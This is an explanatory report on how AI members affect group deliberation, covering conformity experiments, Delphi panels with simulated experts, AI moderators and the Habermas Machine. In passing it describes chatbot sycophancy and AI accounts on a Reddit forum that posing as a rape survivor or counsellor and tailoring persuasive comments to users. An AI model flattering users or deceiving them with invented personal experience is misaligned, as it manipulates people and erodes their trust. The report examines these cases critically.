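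On these proposals, the polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, whereas the chats left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the chats failed to narrow it because of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of 616 people who spoke aloud with GPT-4o, found sycophancy in nearly every conversation but found no effect of it on opinion change. Another possible explanation is that people at a poll meet opponents in person, which a chatbot cannot replace. On a panel, people would still meet opponents if an AI member joined a mixed group, but not if it replaced the group.

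### Twenty-four players and one ambiguous shape

People conform to other people even when the answer is obvious. *More Isn't Always Better* recounts Solomon Asch's experiments, in which participants gave the same wrong answer as a unanimous group in 37% of trials on a simple visual task. This fairly high rate of conformity to humans is the baseline for judging how much people conform to AI members.

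Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied what happens as the share of AI agents in a group rises. Each group had 24 members, who all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In every round, the software paired members at random, and each wrote one sentence describing the figure. Partners then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar they were. Human members earned more money for higher scores. After 40 rounds, a group usually had something like a shared description.

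The human players knew that some partners might be AI, but not how many or which ones. All the agents ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Chen and colleagues measured consensus as the average similarity between the members' final descriptions.

| AI agents | People | Consensus | Who moved further towards the other side's opening descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 | Not applicable |
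| 3 (12.5%) | 21 | 0.75 | Agents, but the difference could be chance |
| 8 (33.3%) | 16 | 0.53 | People |
| 12 (50%) | 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 (75%) | 6 | 0.73 | People |

The group with three agents agreed slightly more than the all-human group, and it used words typical of the humans, such as "rabbit" and "sit". With eight or twelve agents, agreement fell well below the all-human level. It recovered with eighteen, but that group settled on words typical of the agents, such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The six people in that group also agreed less with its final description than the people in the group with three agents did with theirs.

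The proposed mechanism relies on two differences between the agents and people. The agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's from the first round, as one would expect from copies of one model. The agents also changed their descriptions less in response to their partners, while people adapted a lot in the early rounds. A person who sees similar descriptions from one partner after another has good reason to treat them as the group's standard, even if the agents don't argue for them or coordinate.

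Part of the recovery at 75% comes from copies agreeing with each other. Twenty-four members form 276 pairs, and when eighteen are agents, 153 of those pairs consist of two agents. The score could therefore be high even if the six people had kept their own descriptions. The measure of movement shows that they did not, but the high score is weaker evidence about the people than it appears to be.

### How far the tangram results reach

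Chen and colleagues recruited 127 people for eight conditions. Each condition had just enough people to fill the human seats in one group, so each row of the table describes a single group. Conventions can depend on chance events in the opening rounds, so a second group with three agents might have reached a different outcome. The paper's significance tests can't rule this out, because they compare individuals who had influenced one another for 40 rounds.

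The drop in consensus at one third has more support than the other results. Consensus was also low in two other groups with eight agents, where the agents were instructed to be either more accommodating or more stubborn. However, a group with eight agents running on a smaller version of the model reached a consensus of 0.73. The share at which agents begin to disrupt a group therefore depends on the model, so these results don't establish 12.5% as a safe limit for juries.

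The game also differs from deliberation in rewarding players simply for agreeing. A tangram has no correct description, and players earned money by matching their partners, so adopting a common description made sense. A juror who adopts the common verdict just to match the others is failing at the task. The players came from Chinese universities and wrote in English, so some may have borrowed the agents' phrases because they were better English.

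The experiment shows that many similar members can pull a group towards their starting point without giving reasons. AI agents make up five of the hospital panel's twelve members, or 42%, which is between the two shares at which agreement suffered most. If the agents were copies that opened with the same view of the case, the seven people might take that view for the panel's general opinion before comparing their own.

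### One person facing three agents

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tested conformity on more substantive questions. Each of 127 British and American participants discussed a factual claim and a question of values with three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. In one condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed and two agreed. In a third, one agent opposed the participant from the start, and the two who had agreed then changed sides one after the other. Participants reported their opinion and confidence before the discussion and around each of four rounds of chat.

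On the factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and their confidence also rose quickly. Opinions changed slowest with a single opponent. When the agents changed sides one by one, confidence rose later but ended higher than with a single opponent, perhaps because the gradual shift felt like accumulating evidence. The differences were smaller and less consistent on questions of values.

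Lee and Lee attribute these effects to the pattern of agreement rather than to what the agents said, but their design can't fully separate the two. Three opponents give a participant more opposing arguments than one does, so those arguments may explain some of the faster change. To isolate conformity, an experiment would have to keep the arguments the same and vary only how many agents endorse them.

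The participants' comments suggest that conformity has limits. Some people took repetitive or unresponsive agents for a coordinated bloc and held their own view more firmly. Others dismissed the agents that supported them as yes-men and took the lone dissenter more seriously. Participants seemed to care whether the opinions were independent, but they had to guess this from the style of the messages.

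### Hidden identity and borrowed experience

People can make allowances for AI members only if they know which members are AI. After the tangram game, Chen and colleagues showed each player nine of that player's exchanges and asked whether the partner had been a person or an AI, and how willing the player would be to adopt the partner's description. After adjusting for how similar the descriptions were, willingness was about half a point lower on a five-point scale when players thought the partner was an AI. In the group with eighteen agents, players were more willing when they thought the partner was an AI, but that group had only six people.

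Chen and colleagues conclude that hiding an agent's identity removes a natural check on its influence. But players may have labelled a description as AI because they disliked it, which weakens the evidence. Disclosure may also do little to reduce the influence of a good argument. Hackenburg and colleagues note in their paper on expert persuaders that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

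Disclosure can be valuable even if it doesn't make the AI's arguments less persuasive. A juror who sees five colleagues agree can't judge how much weight to give their agreement without knowing that the five are copies of one model. Secrecy also harms the human members, who may discount each other when anyone in the group could be an unlabeled AI. In Chakraborty and colleagues' student threads, 61% of participants in the all-human groups thought that someone in their discussion was an AI, about the same share as in the groups that included one.

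Identity matters most when a speaker appeals to personal experience. Some of the agents in the student threads had invented personas, and 94% of their posts used words such as "I" or "my". An anecdote about a family dinner does little harm, but members of a citizens' assembly on health care may give great weight to someone's account of a hospital stay. Listeners usually can't check such an account, and they accept it because they believe the speaker lived through it.

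In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months. Some comments claimed a false identity, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. Others were tailored to the user's age, gender and politics, which a second model guessed from the user's earlier posts. A draft of the results reported that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as the average human comment.

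The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and made it public in April 2025. They objected that users had not consented, that the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and that people had come there to talk to other people. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the test unrealistic, that they had read every comment before it was posted, and that the public needed to know about the risk. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish.

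People may behave differently when they know they are talking to an AI, as the researchers argued. The experiments with expert persuaders also withheld partners' identities, but their participants had agreed to take part in a study. The Reddit users had not agreed to take part in one, and some of them had replied to what they took to be a survivor's own story. A forum or an assembly depends on its members trusting that such stories are real, and secret AI members weaken that trust even if all their arguments are sound.

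### Remedies that researchers have tried

The best-supported way to reduce AI members' advantage in argument is to make them write at human length and speed, which eliminated the AI's lead over coached debaters. Training the debaters did much less. They practised against the AI, reread their old conversations and saw what the AI would have said in their place, but they gained only one point, which could be chance.

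Training the listeners is another option. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a short exercise in which people play the part of an LLM in training. Afterwards, their odds of being persuaded by an AI were 42% lower than in a control group. An AI that would otherwise persuade half of its listeners would then persuade about 37%. The result only just reached statistical significance. Persuasion also fell in a scenario that the researchers designed to be ethical, so the training may make people more resistant to good advice as well as bad.

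An organiser can limit the share of AI members to reduce conformity. Of these experiments, only the tangram game varied this share, and its good result at 12.5% comes from a single group with three agents. Changing the agents' instructions is easier. When Chen and colleagues told the eight agents in one group to align with their partners, the group's consensus didn't change significantly, but the ratio of the agents' influence on its ideas to their influence on its wording fell by 43%. Telling the agents to stick to their own descriptions more than doubled this ratio and weakened the consensus. However, an accommodating AI member would be a poor safeguard on a jury, because it would also give up a correct minority view.

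A dissenting voice also helps. *More Isn't Always Better* found that one dissenter among several AI advisers reduced the pressure to follow the majority, which is consistent with Lee and Lee's observation that participants changed their opinions more slowly when only one agent opposed them. But wide disagreement among the advisers confused people and made them worse at judging when to rely on the advice. Organisers should also not tell one copy to object, because participants would mistake the scripted objection for an independent judgement.

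Many procedures could ask people to write down their own judgement before they hear from any AI member. Lee and Lee did this, and so did *More Isn't Always Better*, whose 348 participants gave an answer and a confidence rating before they saw any advice. These first answers make it possible to see who changed their mind after the AI members spoke. But because everyone in both experiments answered first, neither experiment can show whether answering first makes people conform less. To test that, researchers would have to let half of the groups hear the AI members before anyone committed to an answer.

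## Delphi panels: anonymous estimates and feedback rounds

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, at first for military questions. Medical panels now commonly use it to write recommendations on matters that trials haven't settled.

Each of the Delphi method's four parts remedies a fault of ordinary meetings. Anonymity keeps status out of the discussion and lets experts change their minds without losing face. Repeated rounds let them correct a mistake or respond to an argument. Controlled feedback leaves out digressions, and a statistical summary lets the panel finish without anyone having to give in.

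Human Delphi panels have a fairly good record. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups did better than a simple statistical combination of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. They had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

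Delphi's advantage over meetings is too small to appear every time. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) had 227 people answer ten factual questions that called for percentages. Delphi groups matched face-to-face meetings on eight questions and beat them on two, but the overall difference was not significant. With 11 groups per method, the study could have missed a modest difference. Sackman (1974) had earlier called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published.

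The content of the coordinator's feedback seems to affect a panel's accuracy. In an experiment reported in *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970), adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles made people's answers significantly more accurate and led them to change more of their answers.

### Convergence on the wrong number

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that opinions moved markedly closer together from round to round in most of RAND's early experiments. This convergence is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose the median is m and every member moves a fraction w of the way towards it. An answer of x becomes x + w(m − x), so its distance from the median shrinks from x − m to (1 − w)(x − m). The spread is multiplied by 1 − w in each round, whether or not m is right. If everyone moves halfway each time, two revisions cut the spread to a quarter.

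If all members move toward the median by the same proportion, the median doesn't change, because their estimates stay in the same order. More rounds can improve it only if members with worse estimates move more. That may well happen on a human panel, since people who know they are guessing have more reason to move than specialists do. But if the most confident members are wrong, the same process can make the median worse.

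Now suppose seven people estimate a percentage at 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60, so their median is 30. The organiser adds five AI members that run on the same model and all answer 55. The two middle estimates of the twelve are now 50 and 55, so the median rises to 52.5. The table shows what happens if everyone then moves halfway to the median twice.

| | Seven people | Seven people and five AI members |
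|---|---|---|
| Median in every round | 30 | 52.5 |
| Range of first estimates | 10 to 60 | 10 to 60 |
| Range after two revisions | 25 to 37.5 | 41.9 to 54.4 |
| Median of the people alone after two revisions | 30 | 46.9 |

Both panels end with a range of 12.5 points, so an organiser who looked only at the spread would think them equally successful. But the AI members have made the estimate much less accurate if the true figure is 30, and much more accurate if it is 55.

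Anonymity makes this harder to notice because members can't see that one model produced five of the six estimates above 50. An expert who answered 30 learns that half the panel answered above 50 and may reasonably treat that as the view of six colleagues. But the five identical answers carry about as much information as one, for the reason given earlier in the discussion of the effective number of votes.

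The median limits the effect of absurd answers. If all five AI members had answered 1,000, it would have risen only to 55. But it offers little protection against several plausible answers that lean the same way. With a single AI member at 55, the median would have been 35.

### Simulated experts built from one model

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) replaced the whole panel with simulated experts. They used this panel to estimate probabilities for doubts about an AI system's safety, such as whether its developer would shut it down in an emergency. They built the 50 experts from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and gave them 40 roles, including economist and policy analyst. After each round, the experts saw summary statistics and one another's answers. The process stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation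 of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

This design treats agreement as a sign that the work is done. The final average also gave more weight to experts whose answers varied less between rounds, although a simulated expert can give consistent answers that are wrong.

The team tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities came closer to how often the events happened, even though the humans could use news that was sometimes over six months more recent. Calibration is only part of accuracy, because someone who gives every event the same average probability can be well calibrated without knowing which events are more likely. Barrett and colleagues also didn't compare the panel with a single query to the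 same model, so it is unclear what the 50 roles and the repeated rounds added.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran panels of five personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, on two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. One set of questions came from a study in which human experts had estimated how much LLMs would help ransomware gangs. In the first round, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

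Each panel had therefore nearly reached consensus, but on a different answer. Someone who read only one panel's report would see estimates half a point apart and could not know that another model's panel had settled more than four points away. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

Human panels can disagree with each other even more. In another study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that an attacker with an LLM's help would succeed in developing malware, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel came within 5 points of one human panel and the Opus panel within 13, so both AI panels were closer to that panel than the other human panel was. This is a respectable result for the AI panels, but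 it doesn't establish which of the four panels was right.

To check accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz asked the panels a similar question with known answers, which was how often particular AI agents succeed at standard cybersecurity tasks. The panels saw the other agents' results and predicted the missing one. On the three sets of tasks, the two models' average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 points, while predicting the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. But the panels answered only once in this test, so the result supports the accuracy of the models' first estimates but not the value of the feedback rounds that make a Delphi panel different from a survey.

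### Hybrid and simulated panels in medicine

Medical studies have mostly tested whether AI can match the conclusions of human panels. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in three phases. In the first, they asked Gemini to reproduce the conclusions of six published sources, some from Delphi panels and some from guidelines, on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and back pain. In the second, Gemini and six newly recruited sleep experts answered 20 questions about insomnia. In the third, Gemini and six senior experts rated statements about endurance and strength training.

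Speed and Metwally report that Gemini fully matched 38 of 40 published conclusions (95%). The count is uncertain because they give 84% of 32 items in their discussion, and in their appendix they list 53 items with full agreement on 46 (87%).

Even the highest figure is weaker evidence of medical judgement than it looks, because the published experts had agreed with 52 of the 53 statements in the appendix. These statements include advice to avoid bed rest for back pain and to take a proper sleep history. A respondent who said yes to every statement, without using any medical judgement, would have matched the experts on all but one.

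The answers may also have been in Gemini's training data, since the six sources date from 2012 to 2024, before the model's release. Speed and Metwally told it to use only public evidence from before each study, but an instruction can't remove what a model has already learned. They don't discuss this possibility among their limitations.

Gemini is less likely to have seen the answers used in the second phase, because the six experts' answers were new, although the questions came from one of the published studies. Gemini agreed with the majority on 19 of the 20 questions. The exception concerned a newer class of sleeping drugs, which Gemini endorsed because of short-term results, while the experts worried about the lack of long-term data and limits on prescribing.

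Gemini's reasons differed from the experts' more than its ratings did. The experts drew on their own practice, what was feasible in a clinic, and how treatment should change over time. Gemini gave none of these reasons and relied on published evidence, general principles and conditions such as the type of patient. In the strength-training study, it disagreed with the experts on 4 of 159 topics, including whether novices should lift until their muscles fail. An AI member could be useful on such a panel for its knowledge of published research, though it has no clinical experience.

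But there is little evidence for a true hybrid Delphi. The training studies had a single round, so they can't show how experts react when the feedback includes an AI member's estimate. A single facilitator reviewed the answers, classified the reasons and judged whether Gemini agreed. Google, which makes Gemini, funded the work.

A pathology study shows how easily a model can produce consensus. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* (Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues, 2026) repeated a survey about the future of AI in pathology with ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, all from 2024 or earlier. The 24 experts in the original survey had reached consensus on 141 of 180 questions (78%). The team asked each model every question five times at each of three temperatures, and treated each set of five answers as a panel. The models' consensus rates ranged from 83% to 100%.

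On the 39 questions that had divided the human experts, each model's five runs agreed with one another on 33 to 39, depending on the model and temperature. The runs had the same training and no feedback to discuss, so their agreement mostly measures how repeatable the model's answers are. Pantanowitz and colleagues warn that this agreement isn't evidence of validity, and that the original study may have been in the models' training data.

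They also found that answers at higher temperatures differed significantly from the experts' on fewer questions, and concluded that more freedom made the models more realistic. But this could also be because more scattered answers make any real difference harder to detect with five runs. GPT-4o's median matched the experts' about as often at the lowest temperature (46.1% of questions) as at the middle one (46.7%).

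Speed, like agreement, does not by itself show that a panel worked well. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which panels with LLM members reached agreement faster. A traditional three-round study takes three to four months, so the time saved could be valuable, but only if the faster panel's answer is as good.

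### What the forecasting contests add

The best argument for including AI in Delphi panels comes from forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

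Other comparisons gave similar results. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from elite human forecasters on ForecastBench, a public ranking, although the human forecasts dated from 2024 and the comparison relied on extrapolation. On 20 August, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, which was open to both people and bots (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AI systems went on to take the top two places, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

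People still have something to add, since four of the ten professionals in Wilson's contest beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question, so most of the ten-bot team's strength came from choosing the right bots. Organisers can make that choice only if they have a record of which bots have been accurate.

Forecasters can build such a record because the answers to their questions become known. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% receives a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p, a forecast of q has an expected penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p. Forecasters therefore can't gain, on average, by exaggerating or by hedging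 toward 50%. A score on one event is weak evidence of skill, but scores on hundreds of events can distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one.

Most Delphi questions don't get settled this way. A panel may estimate the chance that an attacker with certain skills could break into a certain hospital. Even if such an attack succeeds, the true chance could have been 20% or 80%, and nobody can repeat the attack hundreds of times under the same conditions. Whether doctors should try therapy before sleeping pills depends partly on how to weigh benefits against risks and costs, so no later event will reveal the right answer. For such questions, agreement among the experts often has to be used in place of a score.

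The forecasting results therefore support using AI estimates as evidence, particularly from systems with a good record on similar questions. But they don't make a consensus more trustworthy if it hasn't been checked against outcomes. Many of the pathology Delphi questions concern what laboratories will do by 2030, so researchers could then score the 24 experts and the models against what happened.

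### Keeping the rounds informative

Coordinators could start by reporting human and AI estimates separately. In the worked example, the feedback would show a human median of 30 and an estimate of 55 from one AI model. The experts could then investigate this disagreement, which a combined median of 52.5 would hide while still drawing their estimates toward it. The separation has to begin in the first round because, by the final report, the human median would already have drifted to 46.9, and the two groups would seem to have reached similar conclusions independently.

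The coordinator can report estimates separately without naming anyone, and can tell the experts how many members are AI and which models they run on. Copies of one model should count as a single estimate in the summary, however many personas the organiser has given them. Publishing the first-round spread next to the final one would show readers how much of the agreement existed before the feedback.

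The feedback should include reasons and facts, because members who see only a median can't tell whether they should move towards it. Written reasons can also expose a badly worded question. In the ransomware study, the AI panels' estimates of the typical ransom were far below the human experts'. Lorenz and Fritz read the reasons and found that four of the five members on each panel had started by multiplying the $550,000 average payment by the 30% of victims who pay. The human figure covered only victims who paid. With this stated in the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median.

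Organisers can also include test questions whose answers they know, and use the results to decide how much weight to give each member. For AI members, the answers must have appeared after the model's training, or a good score may only reflect memory.

An organiser can test whether an AI panel member is conforming by restarting it and asking the same question with different feedback. This doesn't work with human experts, who can't forget a median they have seen. One run could include only the panel's median, another only the reasons, and a third an invented median far from the real one. If the estimate moves with the median, even an invented one, the member is conforming, and its agreement in the last round should be given no weight. Lorenz and Fritz ran a related test by withholding evidence. On one set of cybersecurity tasks, the correlation between estimates and true results was −0.40 when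 they hid the names of the agents and the tasks, and 0.92 when they supplied both, so those estimates did depend on that information.

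## AI moderators and AI-written group statements

A Delphi coordinator influences a panel mainly through the summary sent back to it. The moderator of a live discussion has more ways to influence the result, such as deciding who speaks next, when to change the subject and which proposals reach a vote. Deliberative polls limit this power by forbidding moderators to correct false statements, add outside information, take a show of hands or push for agreement. Moderators are left mostly with keeping time and drawing out quiet members, and software can do both.

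### Discussion without a chairperson

On Stanford's online platform, groups of 8 to 15 people meet by video without a human moderator. One person speaks at a time, for 45 seconds by default. Anyone else who wants to speak clicks a button to join a queue that the whole group can see, and a speaker who has more to say rejoins at the back. Someone with an urgent point can interrupt for 15 seconds. Gelauff and colleagues report that early tests favoured this open queue over a weighted one, which was slightly more equitable but harder to follow.

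After 20 seconds of silence, the platform prompts everyone. It also prompts anyone who hasn't spoken for a set time, typically three minutes. Some prompts mention the argument on the agenda that the group has discussed least. Any member can call a private vote on moving to the next topic, and the group moves on if more than half of those who answer, and at least two people, vote in favour.

AI plays a small part in this platform. It transcribes speech, tracks which arguments have come up and flags possible abuse, but a human supervisor decides how to respond to the flags. The rest is ordinary software following fixed rules. Good results on the platform are therefore weak evidence about how an LLM that composes its own interventions would perform.

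### Comparisons with human moderators

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2021 experiment in which 962 Americans discussed climate and energy on the platform, while a control group of 661 only answered the questionnaires. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. They also changed significantly, relative to the control group, on 22 of the 27 questions that most polarised the parties. Republican support for many climate action proposals rose from about 35% to 55% or more.

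This resembles the result of the Dallas poll, which had human moderators. But the topic, year and participants all differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the moderator. Participants' ratings have the same weakness. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*, found users of the platform about as satisfied as people at comparable in-person events, but the ratings came from separate events, and the team had built the platform.

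Two experiments assigned moderators at random. *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* (Herne and Grönlund) describes a Finnish Citizens' Parliament whose 671 members discussed drug policy and fuel taxes in groups of about ten. Some groups met in person with a human moderator, some on Zoom with a human moderator, and some on the automated platform. In all three settings, people learned about the topics, changed their opinions in the same direction and became less polarised. The degree of change differed slightly, but overall the setting did not affect the outcome.

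Each setting had about 220 people, so a comparison between two settings has a margin of error of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, or more if group members influenced each other. The experiment could therefore have missed a small disadvantage, though probably not a large one. Stanford University was one of the organisers, according to Sitra's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*. Participants in the other experiment, in Nepal, used an audio-only version of the platform, and Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held there too.

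There is less evidence on software that intervenes more actively. Conference notes on snurb.info describe 40 half-hour online discussions about climate change, in which human and AI moderators encouraged people to listen to each other. Both improved the quality of listening somewhat, and the AI moderators improved it very slightly more.

### Who changes places

People's opinions can converge while their order stays the same, as on the Delphi panel where everyone moved halfway to the median. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for signs of real reconsideration in two large polls on Stanford's platform, one about virtual worlds and one about generative AI. They checked whether people's order from least to most supportive had changed, which it would not have if they had merely drifted towards the average.

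The measure is Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of people before and after the event. It equals 1 minus twice the share of pairs that swap places, so a τ of 1 means that no pair swapped. People who deliberated had a lower τ than the control group on 97% of questions in the first poll and 93% in the second.

The effect is consistent but small. In the first poll, the median τ was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for the control group, who only answered the survey twice. This means that about 38% of pairs swapped order among participants and 35% in the control group, a difference of two or three swaps per hundred pairs. Some of that difference may come from reading the briefing rather than from the discussion, since the control group had neither.

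Deliberation didn't always bring participants' opinions closer together. In the first poll, their spread grew on 39% of questions, compared with 3% in the control group.

Goyal and colleagues studied what changed people's opinions at a third event, held with 38 American colleges and universities. An LLM rated 6,232 statements for how far they supported the proposal, how well they justified their position and whether they added anything new. Where average support was one point higher on a 0-to-2 scale, the room's opinion moved 1.6 points further toward the proposal on a 0-to-10 scale. Even people who had not spoken on the topic moved 1.2 points further. The link was stronger in rooms where speakers justified their views, but new ideas made no measurable difference.

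This fits the hope that people respond to reasons, but the justification score counted examples and anecdotes as justification, so a moving story could score as well as a sound argument. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because people already persuaded by the briefing would both speak in favour and change their answers.

### Seven minutes with a chatbot

AI can also prepare people for a discussion without taking part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies in a text chat: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people on Medicaid to work, or letting police use live facial recognition.

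Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them what they thought, what they knew versus what they assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral and not to supply facts. Others answered similar questions in writing, without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone in a group had the same preparation.

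An LLM then scored the discussions for how well people justified their positions, respected others and worked towards agreement. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, so about 62% of them scored above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing, which did no better than the video groups. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed at the start, and the preparation made no difference in groups where nobody held an opposing view.

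| | Chatbot | Written reflection | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 128 | 132 | 131 |
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Average change from start to finish, on a seven-point scale | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the widest gap within a group during discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The chatbot led people to change their minds earlier, but not more often overall. The direction of change was also the same in all three conditions, which is some evidence that the chatbot didn't steer people.

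The quality scores are weaker evidence than the experiment's size suggests. Google's Gemma 4 was both the chatbot and the judge, so participants may have scored higher by picking up its phrasing, though human checks on 108 messages supported the scores. The chatbot groups' gains over the video groups in justification, consensus-building and respect for counterarguments were each too small to rule out chance, but the chatbot groups did justify their positions significantly better than the groups that had reflected in writing. The scores also measure how people talk rather than whether their reasons match the policies they support, which is what the DRI measures.

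### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

An AI mediator has more influence than a moderator or a chatbot that asks questions, because it writes the text the group may adopt. The best-known one is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who emphasised the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It works in six steps:

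1. Each member of a small group privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM drafts many candidate statements for the group, for example 32.
3. A second model, called the reward model, uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, and the group sees one or more of the top candidates.
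5. The members rank the statements they see, then write critiques of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to draft new candidates and runs the simulated election again. The members rank the revised statements and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements. The reward model was small and already dated, but it predicted rankings better than a large general-purpose LLM because the team had trained it on real people's rankings.

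The voting rule can also change which statement wins. Suppose five people would rate statement A at 7, 7, 7, 2 and 2 out of 7, and statement B at 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5. The Schulze method uses only each person's order of preference, so A wins by three votes to two, although the majority rate B only one point lower and the minority rate it three points higher. A rule that maximised the average rating would pick B, as would one that maximised the lowest rating. But both of those rules compare the strength of different people's preferences, and they reward anyone who exaggerates.

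The method also differs from the process by Fish and colleagues described earlier, which produces several statements so that each large enough bloc gets one it can accept. The Habermas Machine produces one statement for everybody, so minorities have no comparable guarantee.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The lead is modest, but the AI wrote each statement in seconds, while the humans needed several minutes. The comparison did not include questioning the parties, which a mediator in a real dispute could do.

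Opinions within the groups moved closer together after AI mediation, but not when people simply shared their opinions with each other. This doesn't show how AI mediation would compare with a deliberative poll, where people have briefings, experts and a moderator. Opinions may also have moved closer because the minority gave way.

To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues converted opinions and statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how close the statements were to the opinions. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the size of each group. The statements revised after the critiques gave the minority more than proportional weight, perhaps because people who disliked the first draft had more to criticise. Participants saw no significant difference between AI and human statements in how well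 they included the minority position.

The team repeated the experiment with a sample chosen to match the British population and got similar results. This was a useful check because most of the training data came from volunteers on a crowd-working site, too few of whom were over 65. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues describe a more independent test in Finland. In spring 2026, the experiment randomly assigned about 400 university students to discussions that varied in whether AI was used to learn about the topic and whether it was used to combine viewpoints. This design can separate the effect of a better-informed group from the effect of the drafting.

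### Agreement on words and agreement on reasons

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that the Habermas Machine optimises statements for agreement and that isolated people typing to a machine aren't deliberating. He thinks people learn what others value and come to respect them through friction with one another. The Habermas Machine experiments measured endorsement and opinion but not trust, respect or empathy between participants.

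Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the design confines people to producing and rating opinions, so they do not work out an agreement themselves.

Endorsement is also weak evidence of shared reasoning. If a group endorses the statement "Any change to the voting age should go together with better civic education," one member may read it as a plan for lowering the age soon and another as a reason to delay. Both can rate it highly while disagreeing as much as before on whether 16-year-olds should vote. Selecting statements for approval does nothing to expose this difference, and if clear statements lose supporters, a system that selects this way will tend to choose vague ones.

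Human negotiators also use vague wording, and sometimes an ambiguous agreement is better than none. Tessler and colleagues also found that the statements were informative. The objection is strongest when an organiser presents the statement as the group's considered view. Researchers could test it by asking members afterwards what the statement commits them to and why they support it, then comparing their answers. If members of AI-mediated groups gave more contradictory answers than members of face-to-face groups, AI mediation would have raised endorsement but left members with less agreement about what they had endorsed and why.

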